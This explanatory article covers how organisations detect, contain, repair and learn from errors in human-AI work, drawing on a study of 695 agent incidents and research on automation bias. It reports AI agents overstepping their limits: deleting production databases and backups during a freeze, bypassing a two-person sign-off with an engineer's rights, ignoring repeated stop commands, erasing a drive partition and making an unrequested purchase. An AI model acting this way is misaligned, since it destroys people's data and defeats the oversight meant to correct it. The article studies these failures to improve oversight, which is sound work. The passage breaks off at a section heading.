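# How organisations find, review and correct mistakes when people work with AI systems

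## What error management is, and what AI systems change about it

Error management is how an organisation detects errors after they have occurred, contains them, repairs the damage and learns from them. Researchers distinguish it from error prevention, which aims to keep errors from happening. The idea developed around human work, in fields such as aviation and medicine, but it also applies to human-AI teams, in which people and one or more AI systems together produce a single result. The software may only draft or recommend, or it may be an AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as changing files or sending messages.

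In an accounts department, for example, an AI system reads incoming invoices and drafts payment approvals, and a manager signs them. A supplier resends an invoice for €14,200 under a new number, so the system drafts an approval for a bill the company paid three weeks earlier. The manager signs, and the company pays it a second time.

Four jobs follow, and different people may do them. Someone has to detect the error, perhaps a clerk reconciling the bank statement at the end of the month or a supplier who calls to report it. Someone with the necessary information and authority then has to decide whether to ask for the money back or take it as credit, and whether to keep using the AI drafts or suspend them until somebody understands the cause. Repair means recovering the €14,200, correcting the ledger and searching past months for other duplicates. Learning means changing the process so that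 the error does not recur, for instance by having the software compare supplier, amount and date instead of only invoice numbers. A department can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another; for example, it may always recover its money but never find out why it keeps paying twice.

An error here is an avoidable output or action that departs from what the task required. If the manager had noticed the duplicate before signing, the draft would have been a near miss, an error that someone catches before it does harm. Because she signed, it became an escaped error, one that passes every check and gets used. The software fault is the same in both cases, so the department can learn as much about the cause from the near miss as from the lost payment, without losing the money.

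Definitions of error written for human workers usually depend on intention. *Organizational error management culture and its impact on performance* (van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, 2005) defines errors as unintended deviations from plans or goals, together with wrong actions that result from lack of knowledge, and distinguishes them from violations, which are deliberate. Love, Matthews and Fang (2026) add that action errors, violations and errors of judgement have different causes and so need different responses. These distinctions are harder to apply to software. In 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, one of 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). An employee who did that knowingly would have committed a violation. Judging the agent's action against its task avoids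 having to decide what, if anything, the agent intended.

### Preventing errors and managing them

Error management starts from the claim that no organisation can prevent all errors. Van Dyck and colleagues compare it to stress management, which leaves the source of stress in place and works on the response to it. Their examples are the undo function in software, the containment shell around a nuclear reactor, and the cross-checking between pilots that catches an error before it has consequences. They recommend combining error management with prevention, because prevention alone leaves an organisation unprepared for the errors that still occur and gives it fewer chances to learn. Psych Safety's *Errors in Organizations*, a summary of a review of about 65 studies, describes prevention and error management as rival schools. The first works through routine, standardisation and control. The second,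 which it associates with the psychologists Michael Frese and Nina Keith, treats errors as feedback.

Two studies link error management to company performance. Van Dyck and colleagues approached 300 medium-sized Dutch firms and obtained usable answers from 65. In these firms, 350 managers rated how openly people discussed errors and how quickly they detected and corrected them. Firms with higher ratings also did better against their own goals, with a standardised coefficient of 0.42 after controls for age, size and industry. On an outside index of economic health the coefficient was 0.51, but the index covered only 25 of the firms, and the regression as a whole was not statistically significant. A second study, of 47 German firms, found a positive relation with changes in profitability. These are correlations, and firms that are doing well may find it easier to be relaxed about mistakes.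 In the Dutch survey, managers also rated both how their firm handled errors and how well it met its goals.

In interviews for the same study, two managers from each of eight firms described recent errors, including a print run of three million letters whose addresses did not line up with the envelope windows. Only one of the 16 managers said their firm had an explicit approach to errors, which was to prevent them.

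Experimental evidence supports a more limited version of this conclusion. *Error prevention, error management, or both?* compared error prevention instructions, error management instructions and a combination of the two. People given prevention instructions had fewer thoughts about the task and more negative thoughts about themselves. Management instructions made errors seem less threatening, but they mostly reduced harm and had little benefit beyond that.

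Any organisation that buys an AI system faces a version of the same choice. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes two strategies. An organisation can restrict use to systems with proven high reliability, or it can accept less reliable ones that raise efficiency and put them under strict human oversight. The second strategy depends on the oversight working, so in the accounts department the manager would need enough time and information to make a real check before signing.

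### The front line and the organisation behind it

The psychologist James Reason spent much of his career arguing that it is too narrow to ask only why an individual made a mistake, such as why the manager signed off on the duplicate payment. *Human error* (2015), a summary on the US patient-safety site PSNet, contrasts the person approach, which blames individuals, with the system approach, which examines the conditions under which they work.

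Reason's scheme has two parts that readers often confuse. One part classifies the errors people make. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) distinguishes slips and lapses, where the plan was sound but the execution failed, from mistakes, where the plan itself was wrong. A manager who means to reject a draft but clicks "approve" has made a slip. If she approves it because she wrongly believes that a new invoice number always means a new purchase, she has made a mistake.

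The other part concerns where in the organisation problems arise. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when holes in many slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses already present in the organisation. Reason argues that nearly all adverse events combine the two. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues divide the theory into four levels, starting with unsafe acts and moving back through the preconditions for those acts, supervisory factors and organisational influences.

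For the duplicate payment, the signature is the active failure. The latent conditions might include a matching rule that compares only invoice numbers, a manager with 300 drafts to clear before five o'clock, and a purchasing decision that relied on her signature as the safeguard. Wang and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure, in which a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS, along with its backups. The agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains. The token could also be used to delete production data, a weakness that existed before the agent started work.

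An AI system can fit into this model at more than one level. Its output can be the act at the front line, and its untested behaviour can also be a latent condition that has no effect until something triggers it, such as a supplier sending the same invoice twice.

Some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents, and researchers in the 1980s and 1990s studied them under the name of high-reliability organisations. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), sets out the five habits that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld ascribed to them in 1999:

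1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff study every known failure and near miss, and they treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People with different training offer competing explanations of the same event, and adversarial reviews are frequent.
3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always has a detailed grasp of what the system is doing and whether its known inputs explain it.
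4. Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
5. Under-specified structure. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads widely instead of following one reporting line.

The habits come from descriptions of organisations that already had low error rates, which are weaker evidence than a trial in which only some organisations adopt them. The habits are also easy to undermine. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents.

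Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police. Across 15 public events, the system led to 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Staff in a control room could check every alert, but an officer wearing a camera and facing someone believed to be armed could not, so the same software would be far more dangerous in that setting.

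### Three positions for a person

Which of the four jobs a person can still do depends on when she checks the AI system's work. In the accounts department, the manager could approve each payment before it goes out. She could instead supervise the system as it pays invoices through the day, with a means of stopping it. Or she could wait until Friday and review a list of what it paid that week.

Approval is the position most likely to turn an error into a near miss, but it requires a person's attention on every item. It can also fail without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues list several ways this can happen: the agent skips the checkpoint, the checkpoint is missing for the one operation that matters, or the person starts approving without scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. An agent can also inherit the access rights of the person the checkpoint relies on, as Amazon's Kiro agent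 did when it bypassed a two-person sign-off with an engineer's rights.

People supervising an AI system need to see what it is doing and be able to intervene in time. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop of people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. Supervisors also need to keep paying attention, and David Bates of Harvard University worried at the same event that people will watch AI less closely as its accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues include a fatal Tesla crash that fits his concern. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his last trip.

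Reviewing an AI system's work after it has acted takes the least effort but leaves the fewest options for correcting mistakes. The reviewer can still detect errors and learn from them, but she can repair only those whose effects are reversible. For example, a bank may return a duplicate payment, but a deleted file with no backup can't be recovered.

Many deployments mix the positions, requiring approval above some amount and leaving the rest for Friday's list. The organisation chooses the mix, whatever model it buys. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues observe that if the agent had been configured only to report, it would have returned a list instead of buying the eggs. They conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on the configuration as well as the model. The argument is plausible, but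 it rests on comparing incidents. They propose that future evaluations run a controlled test, with the same model and task under different configurations.

### What differs when an AI system errs

Very little about an AI system's errors is entirely new. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet also repeats down the column, and human consultants made baseless claims with confidence before language models did. The differences are of degree, but they affect all four jobs.

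An AI system can be more accurate than the person it replaces and still leave more errors undetected, if it produces more work than people can check thoroughly. If a department handles N items, a share e of them is wrong, and checks catch a share d of the errors (the detection rate), then N × e × (1 − d) errors go undetected. In an invented example, a clerk drafts 500 approvals a month with 2% wrong, and the manager catches 80% of the errors, so two go undetected. An AI system then drafts 5,000 a month with only 1% wrong, but the manager has no more hours than before and catches 40% of the errors. Thirty now go undetected, fifteen times as many as before, even though the error rate has halved.

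Fluent, confident wording removes clues, such as hesitation and gaps, that might otherwise prompt a reviewer to ask questions. Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated academic references that looked real and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. Wang and colleagues found that in lower-autonomy incidents, undetected errors were most often in outputs that looked just like correct ones.

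A fault in a shared AI system can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a person who misunderstands a rule gets only her own cases wrong. An agent at the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Finding one such error should prompt a search for all the others, which a human slip seldom requires. However, a single correction at the source can stop the error from being repeated.

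An AI agent can act too quickly for a person to stop it. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds. A supervisor watching the screen would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop it within that time, which people can't do reliably. Protection against such actions has to be in place before the agent starts.

### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues collected their cases to classify how the interaction between people and AI agents breaks down. They began with two public collections of press-reported incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 records because the system was not an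 agent, it had caused no actual failure or harm, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people around it.

Two researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes in three stages. They also sorted each incident by how autonomous the system was. At low autonomy a person takes part in each contribution the system makes, while at high autonomy the agent leads and the person delegates, approves its proposals or observes the results. When both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents, they agreed well, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

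| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 170 | 91 |
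| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Delegated authority spreads | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 |

An incident can show several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695. All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues infer that limiting an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes but doesn't eliminate that category of failure. They acknowledge that this finding partly reflects their method, because they built the modes from a collection in which 453 of the 695 incidents were low-autonomy. A collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have yielded different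 modes.

The "when wrong" stage matters most for error management because it covers incidents in which recovery broke down. Undetected failures occur when the detecting job fails, as with the Deloitte references. Where there was no timely intervention, someone could see the problem but had no chance to act before it took effect. At one financial firm, an attacker phrased a request as routine administration, and an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

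In a failed intervention or handoff, a person tries to take back control and cannot. A Meta employee saw an agent deleting her email and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then more than 200 messages were gone. The fourth mode, no effective repair, covers harm that nobody can reverse or put right. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Learning, the last of the four jobs, has no mode of its own. A repository that records incidents one at a time is poorly suited to showing when an organisation repeats an error.

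The table cannot show how often any mode occurs or whether agents err more than people do, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period. Incidents also vary in size, since Lovable's 170 applications count as one incident and so does one unwanted box of eggs. Wang and colleagues warn that press coverage may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that errors caught inside organisations rarely appear. Near misses, which offer lessons with the least harm, are therefore largely missing.

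The search also missed relevant records. The team checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the remaining records would include about 230 more, a quarter of the true total. However, all 23 fitted the existing modes.

Comparisons across the two autonomy columns need similar caution. Of the 60 incidents under "no timely intervention", 54 are high-autonomy. This is consistent with autonomy removing the chance to step in, but it doesn't prove it. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so the columns partly compare old systems with new ones. The high-autonomy column also combines cases where a person approved a plan beforehand with cases where a person saw only a summary afterwards. The repositories do not record how many actions separated the last human input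 from the harm, or whether a checkpoint existed, so nobody can tell from them whether a person in a different position would have caught the error.

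## How well one person checks an AI system's work

Unlike collections of incidents, experiments can show how often reviewers catch errors, because researchers know how many errors they included and can count how many the reviewers find. Most of these experiments come from medicine and airport security, where reviewers look at images, so the results may not apply as well to invoices or written drafts.

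### One review, step by step

Suppose the accounts manager opens the draft approval for €14,200. The supplier, the amount and the system's recommendation to pay appear on one screen, so she sees the system's answer before forming her own.

She then looks for anything wrong. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this search can fail, both taken from research on radiologists. The reader may miss a visible abnormality (a perceptual error) or see it but misinterpret it (a cognitive error). The manager might overlook the new invoice number, or notice it and take it for a new order. Radiologists also tend to search less thoroughly once they have found one abnormality, which researchers call satisfaction of search. A manager who has just corrected a wrong tax code may feel she has finished with that draft.

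Whether a reviewer catches a duplicate payment depends largely on what she compares the AI system's draft with. The payment ledger would show her that the company paid the bill three weeks ago. If she has only the draft, she can judge only whether the payment is plausible, and a second payment of a real invoice would look plausible.

The reviewer will rarely be certain when she decides, so she needs a level of suspicion at which she rejects a draft and a point at which she stops looking and signs. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate thresholds in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Either can move while her ability to tell a good draft from a bad one stays the same.

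### Detection rates and false alarms

A high detection rate alone does not show that a reviewer is good, because a manager who rejects every draft catches every error. Judging a reviewer also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items the reviewer flags as wrong.

The table below applies different reviewers' rates to 1,000 items, 10 of which are wrong. The last two rows use rates from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). In that study, radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a clinic, where cancers were rare, and in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer.

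| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct items flagged (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 10 | 990 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologists in the clinic | 70% | 20% | 7 | 198 |
| Radiologists in the laboratory | 88% | 27% | about 9 | 267 |

A reviewer who flags nothing is right on 99% of the items but catches no errors. At the laboratory rates, reviewers would catch about two more errors than at the clinic rates and raise 69 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a missed error means an untreated cancer, but perhaps not if it means paying slightly too much for office supplies.

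Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separately measures a reviewer's ability to tell two kinds of case apart and her willingness to flag a case. If H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the decision criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before she flags anything. The radiologists' rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.16 in the clinic, compared with about 1.8 and −0.28 in the laboratory. They were more willing to flag an image in the laboratory, and seem to have been somewhat better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

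### Automation bias

A wrong suggestion can lead even an expert to the wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

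| Radiologists' experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more often than the right one. The radiologists also spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The experiment is a limited guide to practice because no working AI system produced the suggestions, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the results compare correct suggestions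 with incorrect ones but don't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marking but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marking. The groups were tiny, so a larger sample might show that false markings affect very experienced readers too.

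Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, tested whether doctors were adopting a language model's assessments as their own. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The notes also showed no significant difference in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment, because the analysis did not count errors caught.

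### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans and colleagues then tested whether the effect occurs in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with confirmed or visible cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session of about three hours. The clinic had missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%), while the laboratory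 readers missed 12% on average. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. Besides the frequency of cancer, the settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Rarity seems mainly to raise the amount of evidence reviewers need before they report a problem. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change reliably (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional searchers showed no significant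 advantage over novices. The true effect on how much evidence people demand may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. If that explanation is right, keeping reviewers attentive would matter more than making them more suspicious.

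The low-prevalence effect can reduce the benefit of buying a better AI system. Suppose the share of wrong drafts falls from 2% to 1%, but the manager's detection rate falls from 80% to 60% because she rarely finds an error. Out of 10,000 drafts, 40 errors would escape both before and after the change. These figures are invented, and the studies of the effect used medical images, baggage scans, objects and letters on a screen. We don't yet know whether people reading a language model's drafts become careless at the same rate.

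### Too little time and nothing to check against

The effect of time pressure is harder to quantify. Burti and colleagues report that several studies found that radiologists detected less during long sessions and high-volume work, but give no figures. Caruso and colleagues compared search experiments with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds, and found no significant difference in how much the rarity of targets affected people. This does not show whether hurried people miss more overall, and the tasks with strict time limits may have been easier.

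Reviewers also cut their checks short when mistakes are rare, even if nobody hurries them. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search noisy images for a letter T with no deadline. When 4% of the images contained a T, volunteers took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide that an image had none. When extra images raised the share to 44%, they took 22.8 seconds. Forcing people to slow down does not seem to be enough. It was one of seven manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried against the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven, short bursts of frequent targets, improved detection. More review hours therefore help only if the manager uses them to search carefully, whatever share of the drafts she is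 asked to check.

A reviewer also needs something other than the AI system's own output to check it against. People defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that illustrates the problem. People from the same pool used the same interface and received equally accurate AI predictions, but did different tasks. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

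A person can compare a suggested species with the bird in the photograph, but she can check little in a hotel review unless she has stayed at the hotel. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, suggesting that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. On either explanation, the people judging hotel reviews were less accurate than the AI alone because they overruled it when it was right.

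### When a person with AI does worse than the better of the two

The hotel result is fairly typical. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by a medium to large margin (g = 0.64). It did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

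The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Tasks that required a choice among fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something showed a gain (g = 0.19) that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the accounts manager does. The losses therefore largely reflect how badly people review advice that is better than their own judgement.

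Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In an update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18), so the problem persisted with more capable systems.

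In the 2024 original, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the task between people and the AI made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Experiments in which people and the AI handled different parts of the task came closer to outperforming both people alone and the AI alone, or did outperform them. These associations come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call them exploratory.

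AI agents carried out the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, so it is also an example of the kind of work this section discusses. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages and had an agent from a different model family audit a larger sample. They concede that models from different families may make similar errors and that larger independent audits are needed. The update agrees with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, so a gross mistake is less likely.

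These results don't mean that organisations should remove the person wherever the AI scores higher. The experiments measured task performance, which leaves out legal and ethical reasons for keeping a person in charge. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

Trials in medicine have had mixed results. In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. Both trials used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

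Sánchez also reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. This shows that radiologists working with AI can outperform two radiologists working without it in routine care, even though radiologists are prone to automation bias. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether the combination beat the AI.

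### Changing how the person reviews

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide for herself before she sees the AI's answer. The manager would compare the invoice with the ledger, record "pay" or "hold", and only then see the system's recommendation. In Sánchez's description of good AI use, a clinician likewise forms her own hypotheses first, then investigates any disagreement with the AI. Sánchez presents this as a conceptual framework that still needs testing.

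People who judge a case before seeing the AI's output can still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their judgements. Some changed their category because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Judging first still leaves a record of what people thought on their own, so an organisation can check how often they defer and whether they were right to. But they have to do the whole task themselves, so the AI saves them little time. Judging first also suits a yes-or-no decision much better than a 200-page report.

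Requiring evidence for each claim gives the reviewer something to check it against. The closest thing researchers have tested is having the AI system explain its answers, and the results conflict. The 2026 meta-analysis links explanations to larger gains, while *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In Dratsch's experiment, the interface could display a heatmap over each mammogram, but the radiologists still followed the wrong suggestions.

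An explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so the same fault may produce both. A bank record or a published court judgment exists independently of the system, so a reviewer can check the answer against it. A reviewer who tried to look up the references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government would have found that some did not exist. This kind of check depends on the reviewer opening the sources, which takes time for every claim. A list of references that nobody opens could do harm, because it makes the draft look better supported. The studies of explanations do not test checking against independent sources, inside or outside a laboratory.

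General warnings about an AI system's mistakes have a poor record of preventing errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

People adjust their reliance on an AI tool after seeing it fail, but only roughly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after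 three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

The experiment measured how willing participants were to rely on the tool, and they did not have to find errors. It still suggests that watching failures changes a person's general trust in a tool without teaching her where to look for errors. The change was also small. A break-even bid would have fallen from $0.45 to $0.25 if participants had expected the success rate they had just seen, although success also depended on how well they wrote their own instructions.

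Repeated practice on specific cases has better support. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection performance, and that international regulations require it. The training teaches screeners to recognise weapons, whose appearance in X-ray images changes slowly. Training on an AI system's failures would take reviewers just as many hours, and somebody would have to revise it whenever a new version failed in new ways.

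### Seeded errors

Airports also test screeners during their normal work. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Known errors placed in real work in this way are called seeded errors. They can measure a reviewer's detection rate, and may also raise it by making errors seem less rare.

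Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the second use in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their first experiment gave 102 students 250 images, 10% of which contained a target. When the researchers seeded the task with 50 extra images that came with feedback, either scattered throughout or grouped in the middle, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In later experiments people searched for two different targets, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the seeded images. People got little or no better at finding targets that never appeared in them. Seeding a manager's queue with duplicate invoices might therefore make her better at finding duplicates but no better at noticing a changed bank account number.

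Chen and Howe got a less favourable result. They compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many seeded targets, keeping the workload the same. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred discs in place of tumours, seeding raised both detection and false alarms, so readers became more willing to flag but not clearly more accurate. They advised against a clinical trial. Only seven pairs of readers took part in the two-reader condition, and seeding was compared with adding a second reader, which is a stronger standard than one person working alone.

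Caruso and colleagues found that giving people feedback on every item enlarges the low-prevalence effect, probably because they keep being told that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra images, and this improved detection.

Field evidence from airports is encouraging but hard to examine. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted Threat Image Projection compared with those that had not, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. However, airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways that affect detection, and its performance data are classified.

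Measuring reviewers is the better-supported use of seeded cases, because Evans and colleagues did it in a working clinic. But it requires many cases. With 50 cancers and a detection rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 test cases, so the results could describe the clinic but not rank its radiologists. The estimate also holds only for errors like the seeded ones, so it will be too high if the AI system makes other kinds of mistakes.

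Seeding also adds work. The students in Becker's first experiment had 20% more images to examine, and about two in five of the images in Chen and Howe's seeded condition had been added only as a test. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and record numbers for every case and block each case from producing an official report. An accounts department that seeds duplicate invoices needs a similar block to avoid paying them.

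## Deciding what gets checked when review time is short

Reviewers can catch errors only in work they have time to read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about patent offices, courts and academic journals, writes this limit as an inequality. If V outputs arrive in a week and each needs L minutes of proper review, reviewers can keep up only if

V × L ≤ C,

where C is the reviewer time available that week, in minutes. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or hurry through all of them, and the overall detection rate d falls either way. The number of errors that escape follows from the earlier formula, here written V × p × (1 − d), where p is the probability that an output contains an error.

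Naito points out that an organisation sees only the errors it catches, V × p × d. If reviewers in a department start to rush, the department will therefore record fewer errors, and its manager may conclude that the AI system has improved.

The inequality is a simplification, and Naito describes it as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Some evidence for it comes from patent examination. Examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion, and research that Naito cites found that they then searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid.

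### Three ways to spend the same hours

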